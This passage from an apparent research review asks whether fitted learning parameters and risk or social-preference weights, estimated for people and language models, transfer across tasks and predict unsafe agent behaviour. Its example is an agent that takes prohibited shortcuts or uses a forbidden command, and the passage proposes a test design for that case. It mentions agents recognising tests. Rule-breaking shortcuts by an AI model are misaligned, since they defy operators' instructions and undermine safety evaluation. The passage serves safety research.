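| Share of gambles accepted | 64.05 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Loss aversion | 35.87 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Bias toward gambling for gains | 27.60 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Inverse temperature | 25.54 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Bias away from gambling on losses | 14.16 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Risk aversion | 2.37 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

The count of accepted gambles distinguished the versions better than any fitted parameter did. Risk aversion had the same ICC as the second group of models in the opening example, possibly for the same reason, which is that the four versions have similar risk aversion. If so, the low ICC does not indicate a problem with the measurement.

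These figures are rough because they come from only four versions. For inverse temperature, the 95% confidence interval for the single-session ICC runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The sessions differed in the order of the trials and options, so the figures provide no evidence about stability under new wording.

A parameter with a high ICC in this table is useful for telling versions apart, but it makes general claims about "GPT" harder to support. For example, the bias toward gambling for gains was negative in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they avoided such gambles more than the stated values would justify. Precise measurements in both models would have given a researcher good reason to expect a negative bias in the next release, but it was positive in GPT-4.1.

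## Testing whether the parameters predict safety behavior

A learning rate can pass every check described so far and still be unrelated to whether an agent takes prohibited shortcuts in its actual work. It would then lack predictive validity, psychologists' term for how well a measurement predicts behavior that wasn't used to produce it. Testing predictive validity requires at least a second task. Studies that have used one, with people or with language models, have had mixed results.

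### The same people in three learning tasks

The best human evidence comes from *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, because each participant did all three tasks in one session. In the butterfly task, participants learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred, and the preferred flower gave a reward 70% of the time. In the box task, one of two boxes gave a coin 75% of the time, the other never did, and the boxes sometimes swapped roles without warning. In the memory task, participants learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate.

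The same people had very different learning rates in different tasks. Their average rate after gains was 0.07 in the memory task, 0.22 in the butterfly task and 0.77 in the box task. Parameter values differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. Language models' learning rates also vary with the task, but less. In the bandit study by Wang and colleagues, the group learning rates rose from 0.09–0.22 when the planets were equally good to 0.17–0.33 when one was better. A safety rule such as "α− must be above 0.1" would therefore mean little without specifying the task.

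A parameter could still be useful if it ranked people in the same order in every task. The next table shows how well each parameter in one task predicted the same parameter in another, after controlling for age. The numbers are regression coefficients for standardized values, so 0 means no relation and 1 would be close to perfect agreement.

| Parameter | Butterfly and box | Butterfly and memory | Box and memory |
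|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate after gains | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate after losses | not estimated | not estimated | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | not estimated | 0.10 | not estimated |

Decision noise and the learning rate after gains each correlated weakly between the butterfly task and each of the other tasks. Neither correlated between the box and memory tasks, which had the least in common. The learning rate after losses and the rate of forgetting did not correlate between any of the tasks. Estimation error alone can't explain these weak or missing correlations. When Eckstein and colleagues simulated agents with the same parameters in every task, each parameter in one task predicted its counterpart in the others. Most of the correlations in people were significantly lower.

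The result for losses is the most worrying for safety claims, and differences between the tasks suggest a reason for it. In the memory task, a failure always meant the response was wrong, so people who learned quickly from failures did better. In the box task, even the right box was empty a quarter of the time, so people did better if they ignored some failures. An agent with a low α− in a gambling game may likewise have adapted to a game where a single loss is weak evidence of a bad choice. It could respond quite differently to a penalty that always follows a broken rule.

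There is almost no evidence on whether habit carries over between tasks, because only the box task's model had a term for it. People who repeated their choices more in the box task tended to have less decision noise and a higher learning rate after gains in the butterfly task. The butterfly model had no habit term, so the effects of habit may have shown up in its other parameters, as happened in the simulations of misspecified models.

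### Instructed priorities in three social dilemmas

Abels and colleagues (October 2026) ran the most thorough transfer test on language models, using Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each agent played three games with a scripted partner for one to five rounds, and both players received 10 tokens per round. In the public goods game, contributed tokens earn money for both players but cost the contributor more than they return. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose part of what they keep if they jointly contribute too little. In the common-pool game, they harvest a shared stock that can collapse. Choices in all three games also affect an environmental score, which earns the players nothing.

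The fitted model values an outcome as

U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − e|X − Y| + gE] / 10

where X is the agent's own money, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The weights m, e and g apply to money, inequality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The parameter a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's payoff. An inverse temperature, a repetition bias, a lapse rate and two planning parameters then turn these values into choice probabilities. There is no learning rate, because the prompt discloses the payoff rules and the partner's strategy. The study therefore provides no evidence about learning from penalties.

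Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas with different priorities and fitted weights separately for each combination of language model, persona and game. The correlation between fitted and intended weights was 0.87 in the common-pool game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.92 in the collective-risk game. These correlations are high partly because many personas were extreme. The fits separated intermediate priorities much less well: the average fitted money weight was 0.471 for personas with an intended weight of one-third and 0.484 for those with an intended weight of one-half.

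Even an extreme persona could have very different fitted weights in different games. Agents told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk game, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the common-pool game. If the remaining weight went to money, an agent with a weight of 0.985 would give up about 66 tokens for one unit of environmental benefit, while an agent with a weight of 0.423 would give up about 0.7. A researcher who tested this persona only in the collective-risk game would badly misjudge its apparent priorities in the common-pool game.

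The agents' priorities may not have changed much. In the common-pool game, restraint can both protect the stock and raise the agent's own earnings, so its choices may not distinguish concern for the environment from concern for money. The prior for the environmental weight had a mean of one-third, and if the game provided little information about that weight, the estimates would be close to one-third.

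Next, Abels and colleagues used all the parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of an optimal planner that knew the persona's intended priorities. Parameters fitted in the collective-risk game transferred best. This is evidence that behavior in one game can help predict behavior in another, but the planner is a weak baseline. It almost never deviates from its preferred action, so it scores very badly on likelihood whenever an agent chooses a different one. Abels and colleagues attribute most of the fitted parameters' advantage in likelihood to this. The agent's average contribution in the first game would have been a stronger baseline.

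The transfer test also can't show which parameters helped, because all of them moved together. The high correlations are for priorities, and there is no comparable result for the inverse temperature or the repetition bias. Abels and colleagues caution that "joint estimation does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making". For example, an agent that contributes little may care little about its partner or may fail to plan ahead.

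The agents also took 15 economic choice tests, such as dividing money with a stranger, most of them established in research on people. Without a persona, all three language models weighted the partner's payoff about as heavily as their own in these tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games. A model fitted to the test choices consistently underestimated how much money the agents would secure for themselves in the final round of each game.

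With personas, however, the weights fitted to the same tests had a correlation of 0.83 with the instructed priorities. A persona affects behavior in both the tests and the games, which makes the two appear to measure the same trait. This can mislead safety studies. A researcher could test three language models under 24 personas, find a strong correlation between a fitted parameter and unsafe behavior across the 72 combinations, and learn mainly that the language models follow their prompts. For an agent deployed without a persona, the relevant comparison is between language models tested without one.

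### Risk attitudes and internal risk signals

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six language models without personas on three tasks: steering a drone through wind, assigning patients to levels of urgency and investing money. In each task, the model rated the risk from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed its decision on a five-point scale from cautious to bold. They then fitted a curve relating decisions to ratings. The curve's average height gives the model's risk attitude, and the curve's slope shows how strongly the model's decisions respond to the risk it perceives.

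Five of the six language models ranked in the same order of risk attitude in all three tasks. This is unlikely to be luck. If the orders were random, the probability of this agreement would be 1 in 14,400 for a given set of five models, and at most 1 in 2,400 if the researchers could leave out any one of the six. The sixth model, Grok 4, was the least cautious in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Including it lowers the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others from 1 to 0.33. A pattern that holds for most language models is therefore not enough to justify a prediction about a new one.

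The order of the slopes did not carry over between tasks. The slope is the closest equivalent of β in this study, since it measures how strongly decisions follow an internal estimate. The risk attitude is closer to an average decision, adjusted for how risky the situation seemed. In Eckstein and colleagues' study, by contrast, decision noise was among the parameters that carried over best. Assuming that β or any other parameter carries over would be unsafe without testing it on the tasks in question.

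Skill at avoiding losses may not carry over from one task to another either. In the gambling study by Li and colleagues, the language model that preferred the good decks in every variant also played a betting game. It always bet on the more likely outcome but hardly changed its bet size when the odds changed.

Small changes to a task can also change the unsafe rate. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had Llama-3.1-8B play a slot machine that loses money on average. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to choose one stake of up to $70 and keep it, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake each round under the same limit. Part of the difference arose because the model usually stopped after its first loss when the stake was fixed. Still, the bankruptcy rate under one rule would have been a very poor predictor of the rate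 under the other.

Lee and colleagues also looked for a signal of risk inside Llama and Gemma-2-9B that would hold across three gambling games. In each game, they trained a readout to predict from the network's activations whether the agent would go bankrupt or stop voluntarily. In Gemma, the readouts for different games used almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03 to 0.04 (identical directions would have a similarity of 1). A readout of betting behavior trained on one game and applied to another did worse than always predicting the average. Directions averaged from two games carried a weak signal about the third.

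A second experiment found more in common between the games. Lee and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between bold and cautious decisions in one game, then added it to Gemma's activations in another. The bets changed as predicted in seven of ten combinations, one short of the threshold they had set in advance. All three failures were in a game where Gemma already took the gamble on 82% of rounds, leaving little room for an increase. Within a game, adding the direction that best predicted bet size did not change the bets. A measure can therefore predict risky behavior in one task without capturing what influences it across tasks, and the same could be true of a fitted α or φ.

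### No direct test so far

No published study appears to have fitted α, β or φ to a language model's safe and unsafe choices and then compared the fitted values with the model's behavior on separate safety tests. Claims that these parameters measure safety traits are therefore based on analogy.

The closest evidence comes from *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which 341 people did a paid task that measured their willingness to take risks, then played a game about an AI development race where they chose between safe and unsafe actions. The correlation between their risk scores and their unsafe choices was −0.015, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.09. A sizable correlation between the two measures is therefore very unlikely, although the underlying relation could be somewhat stronger if the scores were unreliable. The risk score is not a learning parameter, but it seemed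 at least as relevant to the game as a learning rate from a bandit task would be.

In the same game, changing a language model's risk persona from the most cautious to the boldest raised its share of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. *Humans Are More Diverse* attributes this increase to the prompt and does not treat it as evidence of a stable risk preference.

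Questionnaires have done no better. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with behavior in practical tasks such as writing reference letters. None of the tests predicted the behavior. For sexism and racism, some correlations were negative, so models with worse scores tended to show less of the bias in practice. Scores on these tests did correlate with each other as theory predicts, which is one of the usual checks of whether a test is valid.

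Some studies of learning and choice models relate fitted parameters to other measures, but usually within one task. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, for instance, relates fitted parameters to how often agents switched in the same game. This can confirm that a parameter reflects the behavior it is named after, but not that it predicts anything new, because the parameter and the switching rate are both calculated from the same choices.

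In the predator task, Okada and colleagues used each agent's choices with a partner to estimate how much weight it gave to the partner's outcome. They also asked the agents to divide credit and blame after each trial. People who gave their partner more weight were less inclined to claim credit and avoid blame (a correlation of −0.25). In the agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 after the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. The fitted weight was therefore only weakly related to the agents' judgments about responsibility, even though both came from the same trials.

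### The test that would settle it

A proper test would fit the parameters in one task and use them to predict unsafe actions in another. The first could be the shortcut task, with changing rewards and enough penalties to estimate α−. In the second, the agent might maintain a software project with instructions not to use a command that sometimes finishes the work faster. A program would record every use of the command. The researcher should write down the predictions before running the second task.

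Finishing faster has no value in points, and β depends on the units of reward, so the researcher has to assume a conversion, such as "saving ten minutes is worth as much as one point". Choosing a separate conversion for each language model after seeing its behavior would make almost any parameters appear to predict that behavior. Instead, the researcher can estimate one conversion from all the language models except one, use it to predict the behavior of the one left out, and repeat this for each language model.

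The predictions then have to beat simpler ones, made for the same language models with the same care:

| Baseline | What it needs | What a win over it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other language models | Their unsafe rates in the second task | The parameters carry information about this particular language model |
| Past unsafe rate | The share of shortcuts in the first task | The parameters add something to a simple count |
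| Win-stay, lose-shift | How often the agent repeats an action after a reward and leaves it after a penalty | The parameters add something to the most obvious responses to outcomes |
| Another language model's parameters | Fits from the first task, assigned to the wrong models | The match between parameters and language model matters |
| Short pilot | A few runs of the second task | Fitting the first task is worth the effort |

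Win-stay, lose-shift may be the hardest of these to beat without running the second task. In both tasks where Eckstein and colleagues estimated the learning rate after losses (α−), a low rate went with a tendency to repeat unrewarded choices. If α− mostly reflects how often the model repeats a choice after a loss, it can't predict much better than that count does, and it may do worse because fitting adds error. As when comparing learning models, the researcher should score the choices that follow a penalty separately.

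The number of language models is the main practical limit. If α− has a correlation of 0.3 with unsafe behavior after allowing for the past unsafe rate, a study would need about 86 language models for an 80% chance of detecting it. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) shows that large samples are possible, with 54 language models and eight surveys, lottery tests and dilemma tests. But 54 independent models would be enough only for a correlation of about 0.38 or more, and these models came from six companies, so they are unlikely to be fully independent.

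Researchers could reuse some existing safety tests. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares 11 language models' self-reports with their behavior in tests of risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, both within one session and across separate sessions. Adding a learning task before those tests would provide a small first check of whether fitted parameters predict any of these behaviors.

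### What a past rate cannot foresee

The best argument for fitted parameters is that they could predict how an agent will react to a penalty it has never faced. A past unsafe rate can't do this because it only describes behavior under the old conditions. *BAITBENCH* found that two agents with similar unsafe rates behaved differently under a new rule. A learning model at least makes a definite prediction about how an agent will behave after rewards change.

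For example, an agent has α− = 0.3, β = 4, no habit, and a preference for the approved action of c = 1. It currently estimates the shortcut's value at 0.5 and the approved action's at 0. The log-odds of the shortcut are 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, so the agent takes it 73% of the time. So far, the researcher has seen only single penalties of 1 point, after which the agent took the shortcut again 31% of the time.

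| What happens next | Prediction from the past unsafe rate | Prediction from lose-shift | Prediction from the learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty of 1 point | 73% | 31% | 31% |
| Two such penalties in a row | 73% | 31% | 11% |
| One penalty of 3 points | 73% | 31% | 4% |

Lose-shift depends only on whether the last outcome was a penalty, so it makes the same prediction regardless of the penalty's size or how many penalties came before. In the learning model, a larger penalty produces a larger prediction error, and a second penalty lowers the estimate further. The parameters also distinguish between agents that took the shortcut equally often in the past. An agent with α− = 0.03 and otherwise identical values would also start at 73%, but would still take the shortcut 64% of the time after a 3-point penalty. If real agents followed these predictions, a developer could estimate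 in advance how large a penalty would be needed to discourage the shortcut.

Xie's simulations provide some support for this idea. In a task with four options and drifting rewards, a simple learning model with one learning rate and one inverse temperature predicted choices less accurately than the fine-tuned Llama (an average error of 0.556 against 0.392). But it better predicted how the agents' behavior would change under different rewards (an error of 0.407 against 0.539).

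This advantage disappeared in Xie's other task, in which agents searched a grid where neighboring squares had similar rewards. The simple model treats every square separately, so it can't represent an agent that generalizes from one square to the next. Llama was better than the simple model at predicting both the choices and the response to replaced rewards. When Xie instead fitted equations of the correct form to each agent, replacing the rewards raised the prediction error by 1.444, close to the increase of 1.504 under the true rule. Fitted parameters can therefore predict behavior under new rewards well if the equations contain the processes that matter. Nobody knows whether the usual equations contain those processes for a language model deciding whether to break a rule.

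Language models also differ from Xie's simulated agents in that they can read. If the prompt includes an announcement that the forbidden command now carries a 3-point penalty, an agent may stop using the command before receiving a penalty. The learning equations have no term for an announcement, so they predict no change until the first penalty. The second task should therefore introduce its new penalty partway through, with an announcement in only half of the runs. The parameters have a fair chance of predicting behavior in the unannounced runs, so failure there would mean that they fail even under the conditions that suit them best. If they predict behavior only in those runs, they will be of little use for agents whose operators state the rules in the prompt.

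Even if fitted parameters predict safety behavior well, a short pilot may be a simpler way to get the same information. Language models are easy to rerun, so a developer who wants to know how an agent reacts to a new penalty can usually impose it in a test environment and count the unsafe actions. Fitted parameters would be most useful where a realistic trial is impossible, for instance because the action is irreversible or the agent recognizes the test, but these situations are also the least similar to the tasks in which researchers have measured the parameters.
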